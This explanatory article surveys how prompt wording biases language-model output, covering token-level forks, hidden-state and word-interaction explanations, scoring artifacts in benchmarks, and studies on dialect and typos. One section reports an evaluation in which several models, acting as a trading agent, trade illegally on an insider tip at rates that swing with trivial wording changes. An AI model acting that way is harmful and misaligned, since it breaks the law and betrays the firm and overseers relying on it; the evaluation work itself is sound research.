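# Prompt wording as a source of variation and bias in language-model text, and the case for screening prompts

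## How a prompt's wording affects what a model writes

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing the text it is given, called the prompt. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words often lead to different answers, and researchers call the size of this effect prompt sensitivity. It matters most to people who generate text in bulk. A shop that needs ten thousand product descriptions may use one prompt for all of them, so any oddity the prompt brings out will recur across the descriptions. Many such users therefore test several prompts on a small scale and drop those whose output repeats itself, reads like an official statement or contains false claims. Whether this screening makes sense depends on how wording affects a model and how much of the difference between two answers is due to chance.

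### From prompt to text

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: the chance that this token comes next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the draw produces a token that marks the end. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

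p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The prompt therefore fixes a distribution over all possible answers, and each output is a single draw from it. Running the same prompt again usually gives a different text. This is called sampling variation. Developers can remove it by having the software always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

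Suppose a council employee asks a model to "Describe the town's new tram line", while a colleague writes "Present the town's new tram line". The numbers in the table are invented.

| First token of the answer | Probability after "Describe" | Probability after "Present" | Chance that an answer with this start ends up sounding like a press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| We | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
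| Riders | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Any other | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the overall chance of a press release. For "Describe" it is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 21%, and for "Present" it is about 40%. Changing one word nearly doubles the share of official-sounding paragraphs, entirely through its effect on the first token.

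The table also understates the effect of the changed word, because the word stays in x and affects every later draw. Suppose that "Present" makes each token of a particular official-sounding 100-token paragraph 2% more probable than "Describe" would. Nobody could notice that difference at a single token, but over the whole paragraph it multiplies to 1.02¹⁰⁰, making the text about seven times as probable.

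There is evidence that a single token can change the rest of a real text in this way. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel or in a spaceship. To look for such forks, they took answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, replaced the token at each position with other probable ones, and had the model finish the text many times. For one quiz question, the completions favoured the correct actress until the 34th token, then switched abruptly to a wrong one. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks.

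Forks seem to be sparse, however. In *Forking Fast*, a follow-up on two small models answering multiple-choice questions, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew hundreds of completions at each position. With that much data, most of the apparent jumps in the likely answer disappeared, leaving long stretches where it barely moved and a few points where it changed sharply. Probably only a handful of the tokens in a paragraph make much difference to where it ends up.

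A small difference may also not show in the text at first. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, left the words of a prompt alone and slightly altered the numbers that represent them inside the model. They used greedy decoding, so chance played no part. In about nine-tenths of the pairs, the original and altered runs began with the same tokens, and the internal difference between them sometimes shrank, but then one token differed and the two texts diverged quickly. The team tested this in only one model, a small one. A steady growth rate fit the results poorly because the divergence came in jumps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the growth rate of an early error as an open problem, so the seven-fold figure above illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate.

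### What belongs to the prompt, and how it can change

Users often control only part of x. In a commercial product, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's words and that users normally don't see. Its tokens affect the probabilities just as the user's do. People who generate text in bulk also use templates, which are prompts with a blank to fill in, such as "Describe the new tram line in ___" with a different town each time. Any effect that a template's fixed words have on the output can recur in every item.

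Changes to a prompt fall into three kinds, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them alike.

- A change of request asks for something else. "Describe what the tram line cost" should produce a different paragraph from "Describe the tram line", and a model that gave the same one would be at fault.
- An added cue leaves the request standing but brings in a tone, a role or a presupposition. "You are the council's press officer" assigns a role. "The long-awaited tram line" presupposes that people were waiting for it.
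- A neutral change should make no difference: an extra space, a doubled colon, "brief" for "short".

Cues in a prompt tend to push a model's answers in a predictable direction. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs stayed the same, but the instructions stressed different relations. One model, Mistral-7B, recognised 19% of the real contradictions under a neutral instruction, 45% under one that stressed contradiction and 1% under one that stressed uncertainty. However, stressing that the second sentence might follow from the first did not help Mistral spot the cases where it did. Kim and colleagues also wrote only a few prompts by hand, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a cue from the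 effect of its exact wording.

The three kinds are not always easy to tell apart. Many studies would treat "Present" and "Describe" as synonyms, but "present" slightly suggests a public occasion, which makes it a weak cue. To judge whether a model overreacts to wording, a reader has to read the prompts and check that they mean the same thing.

### Bias and scatter

Averaging over many runs removes scatter, the variation between runs, but not bias, which is a consistent lean. With the invented figures above, someone who runs "Describe" five times will nearly always see between zero and three press releases, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion about the prompt. Four hundred runs would usually put the share within four percentage points of its true value. Scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Bigelow and colleagues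 found almost exactly that rate in their 2026 data. The 19-point gap between "Describe" and "Present" does not shrink with more runs, but it does become easier to see.

Repeating one prompt cannot show how its wording biases the output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models the same table of gene-activity measurements and asked for a ranked list of twenty genes, using two prompts with nearly the same wording. Even when each prompt produced a very stable list from run to run, the two prompts' lists could differ. They agreed almost completely for some models and had very little in common for others. The paper notes that the two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the gap may be a fair response to a slightly different request. Even so, someone who tested only one of the prompts could have wrongly concluded that a stable list did not depend on the wording.

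Low variance in a model's output is weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compares 132,000 prompt variants, links high scores to low variance, and attributes both to specialist terms and explicit instructions. This is useful advice for getting consistent output, but a prompt can also produce consistent output because it strongly biases the text in one direction.

Whether a lean counts as bias also depends on how people use the prompts. Suppose ten neutral wordings lean in ten different directions and the leans cancel out. Spreading the work over all ten adds variation without an overall bias, but generating ten thousand texts from only one biases the whole set in that wording's direction.

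### Why near-identical prompts give different outputs

The effect of capital letters on a model's answer is much harder to explain than the effect of a cue. Two research teams proposed explanations in 2026, one based on distances inside the model and the other on combinations of words.

Inside a model each token becomes a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them, and uses the list at the last position to work out the probabilities for the next token. This list is the hidden state, h. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function that takes h and returns the log of the probability of some chosen token, such as the letter of the correct answer to a quiz question. Two prompts with the same meaning give two hidden states, h₀ and h₁, which lie a step Δh = h₁ − h₀ apart.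 A Taylor expansion, the usual way of approximating a curve by a straight line near one point, relates this step to the change in output:

Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient, the set of slopes that tells how fast log p changes as each number in h₀ changes. The change in output is roughly slope times step. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then puts an approximate ceiling on it:

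|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The double bars stand for length. If either length were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths, layer by layer, in eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice collections, plus a set of open-ended instructions. In Llama3.2-3B the slopes became gentler in later layers, but the distance between prompts grew from almost nothing to about 70, and the ceiling rose. An image classifier that they trained for comparison instead drew pictures of the same class closer together over most of its depth. They argue that language models lack this clustering and so never learn to treat equivalent prompts as equivalent. The comparison is loose, because a classifier can discard everything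 about a picture except its class, while a language model has to keep track of wording, since the right next word often depends on it.

An upper bound shows only how large a difference could be, so an intervention is more persuasive evidence. Liu and Chu ran one prompt through the model, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the calculation continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability had been 2.49, meaning the probability of the right answer differed by a factor of about twelve. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the gap to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about two. Copying one prompt's internal state into another's run was almost certain to bring the outputs closer. The test shows that these states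 carry the difference, but not why they diverge.

Liu and Chu also found that typing errors moved the hidden state furthest in most of their comparisons, probably because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. Stray spaces and punctuation came next, then swapped words. In nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the raw score behind the next token's probability than the question did. Some of that variation is appropriate, because some templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter and others do neither, so their next tokens should differ. Several templates also open by calling the model a helpful assistant, which is another cue. The analysis covers only one next token, uses a linear approximation that Liu and Chu acknowledge may introduce errors, and does not predict the direction of bias in a longer text.

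Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, take the output apart instead. They start from a score v, the log of the odds that the model gives the correct token. They then mask words in the input, in every possible combination, and record the score each time. From these scores they calculate how much each group of words adds jointly, beyond what its smaller parts add. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. For two words the calculation is

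I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

If the scores were 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the interaction would be 1.2, so most of the 1.5 would come from the pair acting together. The formula for larger groups has more terms, again with alternating signs. The interactions add up to the model's exact score for every masked version of the sentence, and a few large ones account for most of it.

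The team then compared interactions under templates that differed only in formatting, such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS:". One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the capitalization changed, the model switched from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one, chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the part of the score that depended on the negation had almost disappeared.

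More surprisingly, 60–80% of the large interactions in Qin and colleagues' case studies were unstable even though the model gave the same answer under both templates. They call an interaction unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. The answer can stay the same because it depends on the sum of the interactions, and shifts in opposite directions cancel. This suggests that a prompt can pass a check on its answers even when the calculation behind them is less stable than it looks.

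An interaction among four words combines sixteen separate scores, so small disturbances in each can add up to a large one in the result. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, but some of that instability may come from this arithmetic rather than from anything peculiar to language models. Their index does track ordinary behaviour, since models with unstable interactions also changed their answers more often. They tested 50 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on two multiple-choice collections, and checked the main patterns on open-ended instructions, mostly with the Llama-2 family. Larger models were steadier, as were models trained to follow instructions and prompts that included a worked example. Models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks were less steady than those that use all their parameters every time. The method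 takes a lot of computation, because n words require 2ⁿ masked versions. For one open-ended instruction, the team grouped the text into 13 units, which still required 8,192 versions. Like the distance account, the method scores a single token, and it does not explain what in a model's training makes capital letters matter.

The two accounts disagree about hidden states. Qin and colleagues tested distance between hidden states as an alternative measure and found it unreliable because it sometimes ranked instruction-trained models as less steady than their untrained versions, and for one model two ways of measuring distance gave opposite results. But they were comparing different models, whose hidden states may be on different scales, and they looked at distance without the slopes that Liu and Chu multiply it by. Their result is a good reason not to rank models by distance alone, but it does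 not undermine the finding that, within one model, removing the distance between two prompts' hidden states narrows the gap between the outputs.

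## The case that wording is a serious source of bias

Someone who words a prompt also decides some of the output's content, often without knowing it and usually without recording it. In the invented tram example, a council that tested only "Present" would find press-office writing in nearly twice as many outputs as a council that tested only "Describe", and neither would know that the prompt caused the difference. The strongest form of this view is that many published findings about language models have the same weakness, and that a result from one prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model.

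The early evidence concerned accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 53 tasks in which they pick an answer from a short list, changing only the layout of the prompt: the capitalization of labels such as "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering style. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, differed by 76 percentage points between layouts, but the median gap across models and tasks was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the largest gap 56. Even small gaps can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about one time in seven. The gaps also grew when the output had to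 begin with the exact expected answer, which fits the objection that scoring methods exaggerate the effect. These results cover old models and measure only the rate of correct answers, so they don't show whether wording changes the content of a model's decisions, recommendations or descriptions.

### A decision that changed with a company's name

Two years later, Henselmans and Prinzhorn tested how wording affects a model's decisions in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (2025), published on 26 November for the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions. They used a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues had published in 2024. The model acts as a trading agent for a firm close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a merger that is not yet public, and adds that management would be unhappy about insider trading if anyone discovered it.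 The model can trade on the tip, which is illegal, or ignore it.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn wrote 36 new versions of this scenario. Some changed only the name of the AI agent, the manager, the company or the stock. Others changed the punctuation, the layout or the sentence structure, and a few rewrote the whole scenario. They ran each version 300 times on each of seven models, or 10,800 runs per model. They set the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, to 0.7 to imitate ordinary use.

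Four of the models traded illegally at least some of the time: Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-235B. For three of them, the rate was 0% under some formulations and reached between 70% and 88% under others. Llama-3.3's rate depended heavily on the name of the company. It traded illegally in 43.0% of runs at "Meridian Partners", 53.0% at "Granite Capital", 77.3% at "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% at "Phoenix Asset Management".

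Chance cannot explain a gap of 45 points, because with 300 runs sampling variation would usually move a rate by less than six points in either direction. The meaning of the names does not explain much either. A phoenix rises from its ashes, which might be a weak cue in a story about a failing firm, but "Granite Capital" and "WhiteStone Inc" both suggest stone and still differ by 24 points.

The figures for the full set of formulations need more care. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the full write-up, prints only one rewrite at length. In that rewrite, the merger becomes an acquisition, the announcement is now due "tomorrow" and the stock's loss grows from 7% to 8%. A deadline could reasonably affect a decision, although the write-up treats these differences as superficial. The write-up also compares the range over 36 formulations with the range over six repeats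 of the original prompt, and a range tends to widen as the number of results grows. This second problem is minor, because 36 runs of an identical prompt would produce an average range of about 12 points at most, while Llama-3.3's range was 88.7.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused to trade on the tip under every wording, though the shorter summary by Henselmans and Prinzhorn gives the rate of such trades as "near-zero". This is good evidence that wording does not sway every model on every question, but weaker evidence that these models are insensitive to wording in general, as the full write-up acknowledges. If a model's chance of breaking the law is one in a million under one wording and one in ten thousand under another, 300 runs of each will almost certainly show no violations. Wording could still affect these models' answers to a question on which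 they were closer to undecided.

Aithos later repeated the test with 200 rewordings of varying length, running each 100 times. According to *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Llama-3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the exact published prompt and in 1% with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 again never did. Aithos suspects that newer models were trained on the published scenario and discussion of it, and then imitated the misconduct it describes. Some of the difference may arise simply because a much shorter version has to leave something out, perhaps some of the pressure on the trader. Whatever the cause, someone who tested Llama-3.3 with only one prompt would conclude that it readily commits fraud or that it almost never does, depending on whether they used the published prompt or a much shorter one.

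### Why repeating a prompt does not expose its bias

Llama-3.3's answers varied from run to run, which at least gives a user a reason not to trust a single answer. A user has no such reason when a prompt produces the same answer every time. *When Stability Fails*, a gene-ranking study from March 2026, ran two prompts ten times each on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, at temperature 0, which is close to greedy decoding. Each prompt gave a stable list of 20 genes. Between the two prompts, GPT-5.2's lists had 17 genes in common, Gemini 3's had only three, and Claude's had all 20.

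A little algebra shows why the ten runs could not have revealed this. Write the result of a single run, such as a score for how promotional a text is, as

y = m + b + e

The result of a single run can be written as m + b + e, where m is the model's average result over all reasonable wordings, b is the bias of the wording in use, and e is the chance error of that run. Averaging many runs of one wording leaves m + b, and no number of repeats can separate the two. A second wording, with bias b′, gives m + b′. The difference between the two averages is b − b′, which can show that wording matters but not which wording is closer to m. Estimating m requires many wordings. The problem is worse at temperature 0, because e is almost zero and ten runs contain little more information than one.

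The gene study illustrates this argument well but is weak evidence that trivial wording matters. Its appendix includes both prompts. The first is an instruction to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with the statistical evidence for it. The second is an instruction to rank primarily by size of effect and use the statistical evidence only to break ties. The request changed, so Gemini 3 may have produced a different list because it followed the new instruction. Gemini 3 had matched the study's reference list exactly on a prompt almost identical to the first.

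Claude's perfect consistency is less impressive than it looks, because a model that makes little use of its instructions will appear very robust to changes in them. On that same prompt, Claude's list shared no genes with the reference, and in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

### Typing errors, grammar and dialect

Users of a product vary its prompts unintentionally, through typing errors and dialect. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, measured how this affects the content of answers from three small or older models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion).

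In the first experiment, 200 prompts asked for ten film recommendations. Software produced 127 grammatical variants of each prompt by applying every combination of seven rules that drop words such as "the" or "am", and six variants with typing errors. To measure sampling variation, Lacalamita ran every original prompt ten times at temperature 0. Repeated runs of Llama 3.2 moved the average rating of the recommended films on IMDb, a film database, by about 0.02 points. Adding and removing spaces in the prompt raised the average rating by 0.63 points, about 26 times as much. The films recommended after this change had roughly five times as many votes on IMDb, and the share of action films rose by 16 percentage points.

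Grammatical changes had almost no effect on ratings, but they moved Llama's recommendations towards films with between 12% and 19% more votes. GPT-4o-mini's recommendations changed much less, although misplaced spaces still led it to recommend films with about 16% more votes.

The direction of these shifts matters more for the argument than their size. In all three models, every statistically significant change in popularity was towards better-known films. If typing errors only added random variation, some would have led to more obscure films. Lacalamita suggests that a model falls back on safe, popular choices when it has trouble reading the request. That seems plausible, but it also means that part of the effect comes from lost information. One of the six kinds of error scrambles the letters inside every longer word, so that "watched" becomes "wceahtd". A human assistant might also recommend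 something popular in response to such a message.

The second experiment used 1,411 questions about privacy at a university, such as whether a student's classmates may share the student's attendance record with a librarian. The models rated each case from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). For each change to the questions, the table gives the share of ratings that changed and the average shift in points.

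| Change to the question | GPT-4o-mini: ratings that changed | GPT-4o-mini: average shift | Llama 3.2: ratings that changed | Llama 3.2: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" removed | 9% | −0.01 | 19% | +0.04 |
| "Is" or "are" removed | 11% | +0.06 | 28% | +0.44 |
| Letters doubled | 12% | +0.02 | 45% | −0.63 |
| Spaces misplaced | 43% | −0.40 | 91% | −2.13 |
| African American Vernacular English | 42% | −0.67 | 79% | −1.40 |
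| Gen Z slang | 48% | −0.51 | 79% | −1.43 |
| Indian English | 31% | +0.23 | 40% | +0.35 |

For GPT-4o-mini, small grammatical changes mostly produced scatter, moving about one rating in ten but barely changing the average. Some of this scatter may be run-to-run variation, which Lacalamita measured only for the films. Dialect and heavy typing errors produced a consistent bias, usually towards judging the same flow of information less acceptable. Llama 3.2 failed to give a usable rating for 40% of the questions with misplaced spaces, often because it refused to answer.

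The dialect results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions, and in the printed example of Gen Z slang it changed "share" to "spill the tea on", which means to gossip about. Gossiping about a student's attendance is arguably worse than sharing it, so a lower rating may be a sensible response to a changed question. A stronger test would use questions written by speakers of each dialect. DeepSeek's privacy results deserve little weight because the model gave a usable rating for only 15% of the original questions.

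### Studies that measure quality rather than content

Two other studies from 2026 measured the quality of answers rather than their position or tone, although they often sound as if they support the same conclusion.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns strongly that minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. The study reworded questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions, in two ways. Lexical changes replaced medical terms with near-synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". Syntactic changes rearranged the sentences and sometimes replaced phrases as well. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama3, a medical version of Llama3, and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, designed to analyse text rather than write it.

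With the original questions, 98% to 99% of responses were valid. This fell to about 96% after lexical changes and to between 93% and 95% after syntactic ones. Each figure is based on 100 trials, so the larger drop is about five responses per model, close to what chance could produce in any one model. But all five models got worse, so a small real effect is likely. Some of the replacements were also wrong, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", the act of listening to a patient's chest. One reworded question led a model to change a correct diagnosis of chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. This case shows that such errors can happen, but the study's averages suggest that they are uncommon, and the study tested none of the models that a hospital would be likely to choose today.

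The study of 132,000 prompts, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, is far larger. Its authors started from 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini-2.5-flash write ten variants of each. Qwen-plus answered all the versions, and Grok-4-fast served as a model judge, which means that it scored the output of another model, here on a scale from 1 to 100. Across instructions, the mean score was related to the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores of the 11 versions spread around their mean:

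mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

If the scores for an instruction's versions had a standard deviation of 5 points, their expected average would be about 88. With a standard deviation of 15, it would be about 77. The paper calls this a scaling law. Some of the relationship is probably arithmetic, because most answers scored well and a few bad ones would both lower the mean and widen the spread.

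Three features of the design also make the spread hard to attribute to wording. First, only two of the ten variants were plain paraphrases. The others changed the style, inserted irrelevant facts, added typing errors or made the request vague on purpose, and the judge then scored the answers to those vague requests against the original instruction. Second, Qwen-plus appears to have answered each version once, so sampling variation is mixed in with the effect of the prompt. Third, the judge saw all 11 answers side by side and was told to use the full range of the scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences, so even 11 nearly equal answers would have received a spread of scores.

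The most useful result for people who generate text in bulk comes from a follow-up experiment in which software added specialist terms and explicit instructions to prompts. In programming tasks, the average score rose from 77 to 83 and the standard deviation fell from 13 to 8. In creative writing, the added instructions made the stories more alike and halved the standard deviation of the judge's scores, but the average score fell from 79 to 73.

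### Larger and newer models

Most of the large effects so far come from small models or from models that have since been replaced, so it matters whether the problem shrinks as models improve. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared two sizes of model from each of two families, Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It took 239 political statements, such as one on whether event organisers should be able to ask for a vaccination certificate, and rewrote them in several ways meant to preserve the meaning. One turned an active sentence into a passive one, and another moved the emphasis, as in "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, 30 times per version.

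In Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, responses to two wordings of the same statement typically differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the kind of rewrite, while two runs of the same prompt differed by only 0.2 to 0.4. Tripling the model's size to 12 billion parameters reduced the effect of wording by only about a fifth, to 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The subject of the statement mattered more than its wording in every case, and some of the rewrites are less neutral than they look. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that…" implies a contrast with some other document. But the effect of wording on the position the model takes is still well above sampling variation.

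Careful control of the paraphrases may matter as much as size. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) kept only paraphrases that two judges both accepted as equivalent, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models over 262 prompts. This result is a counter-example to the strongest form of the view, at least for one kind of decision. It also supports the suspicion that some larger effects found elsewhere come from rewordings that changed the question.

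Cues, by contrast, still have a large effect on much more capable models. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measured how far eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, took a position in their answers. They did so least when asked to "map out the range of existing opinions" or to say what experts agree on. When the user made a confident claim, the models took a position nearly as often as when the user invited their view, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so even more. A model can reasonably treat these requests differently, but someone writing a prompt template about a contested subject may choose among such phrases for their sound and unintentionally decide how opinionated ten thousand texts will be.

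## The case that prompt sensitivity is overstated

A test score can fall because a model gave a different answer, or because the scoring software failed to recognise the same answer in a new form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring failures account for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

### One correct answer, several scores

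NarrativeQA is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, about the plots of novels and film scripts. A common way to score it compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. The score, F1, combines them:

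F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In an example from Hua and colleagues, the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". One of the two words matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. The table adds two invented answers and a stricter rule, exact match, which gives a point only for identical text.

| Model's answer | Exact match | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
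| Fifty years | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| He was away for fifty years | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 60 years | 0 | 0.50 | No |

"Fifty years" scores no better than a wrong answer, and the full sentence scores worse than one. If the software never credits a wrong answer, then

measured accuracy = c × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct and f is the share of those correct answers that the software recognises. If a model is right 90% of the time under two templates, but the software recognises all of its correct answers under one and half of them under the other, its measured accuracy drops from 90% to 45%.

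### What changed under a model judge

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three closed ones: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the required answer format. All models used greedy decoding. The team scored the results by conventional methods, then again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a model judge. The judge was given the question and checked whether the model's answer matched the reference answer.

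The contrast was largest for Gemma-2, a Google model, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, but averaged 90% under the judge, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which must be a mistake, because 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, about seven times the reported one.

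The team also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. For four models it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

so swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, which means that most pairs of templates gave the same order or differed by one such swap. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

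| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models, those for NarrativeQA cover one open and three closed models, and the rest cover all seven. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, adding the closed models raises the judge's correlation from 0.50 to 0.90, probably because the closed models are so far ahead that their ranks rarely change. Someone choosing among the four open models on GPQA could still reach a different conclusion with a different template.

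The MATH results support the argument well. The conventional scorer for MATH simplifies algebra and checks whether two expressions are equal, and the rankings were already stable under it. The judge also reduced the spread for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.14 to 0.018, so newer training alone does not explain the stability. This weakens the early evidence from Sclar and colleagues, who worked with the same family of models and also saw larger gaps under stricter scoring.

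The ARC-Challenge figures need a different explanation from "Fifty years", because conventional scoring of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters and takes the highest as its choice, without using a written answer. One template included an instruction to reply in a sentence starting "I have chosen option". Such a reply is unlikely to begin with a bare letter, so comparing the letters' probabilities may reveal little about what the model would have written. Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is what blind guessing achieves with four options. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 therefore reflects a change in how the answer was obtained as well as fairer marking. The same caution applies to the explanations of prompt sensitivity by Liu and Chu and by Qin and colleagues, which rely mainly on the probability of a single answer token.

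### More scoring errors, found in 2026

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, nearly reported an effect that did not exist. In a side experiment, they gave a small model the evidence it needed, with or without a wrong hint. Their software marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points. When they read the answers, they found that every one marked wrong was correct but ended with a source marker, which the prompt had asked for. Once they deleted the marker, all 800 answers scored as correct. In another run, the software rejected answers such as "115 students" because its list of accepted answers included only the number.

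In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how much of the variation comes from such failures by running four open models on seven benchmarks with five templates that asked for different answer formats. Phi-4 lost an average of 76 points between its best and worst template, while Qwen-2.5-72B lost 2.4. When the template asked for JSON, a machine-readable data format, Phi-4 usually put code formatting around its answer. The scorer could extract an answer from only 2.8% of these outputs, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and template, each extra point in the share of readable answers was associated with about 0.8 points of accuracy. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which probably cut some off, especially under a template that asked for reasoning first.

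An unreadable answer is a scoring artifact when the goal is to measure what Phi-4 can work out, but it is a real failure caused by the prompt for a shop whose website needs JSON.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Suppose a new template is tested on 100 questions and turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy stays the same, although twenty answers changed. The standard deviations in *Flaw or Artifact?* measure variation in average accuracy, so they cannot reflect offsetting changes like these.

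Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions were either answered correctly under every template or answered incorrectly under every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates matter little. On GPQA, however, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others for 24 of the 50 questions. That count leaves out any question where the model gave different wrong answers under different templates, since those count as stable. *Flaw or Artifact?* thus makes a good case that templates barely affect average accuracy on these benchmarks, but a much weaker one that they barely affect individual answers.

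Other studies have found the same pattern. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts cases that a right-or-wrong score misses, in which paraphrases of a mathematics problem lead to different wrong numbers. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Phi-3 Mini chose the right option for an anatomy question under three styles of prompt and a wrong one under two others, a change that a better scorer would not remove.

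### Questions without a correct answer

A judge that checks only whether an answer matches the reference is supposed to ignore style. One of the NarrativeQA templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* imitates a crime novel, and another asks the model to "Whisper your reply". If the first led to a terse answer and the second to a lyrical one, the judge would rightly mark both as correct. But that difference in tone might be the prompt's main effect for someone generating product descriptions. Matching errors also can't explain the Aithos result, in which changing the company's name changed how often a model traded illegally.

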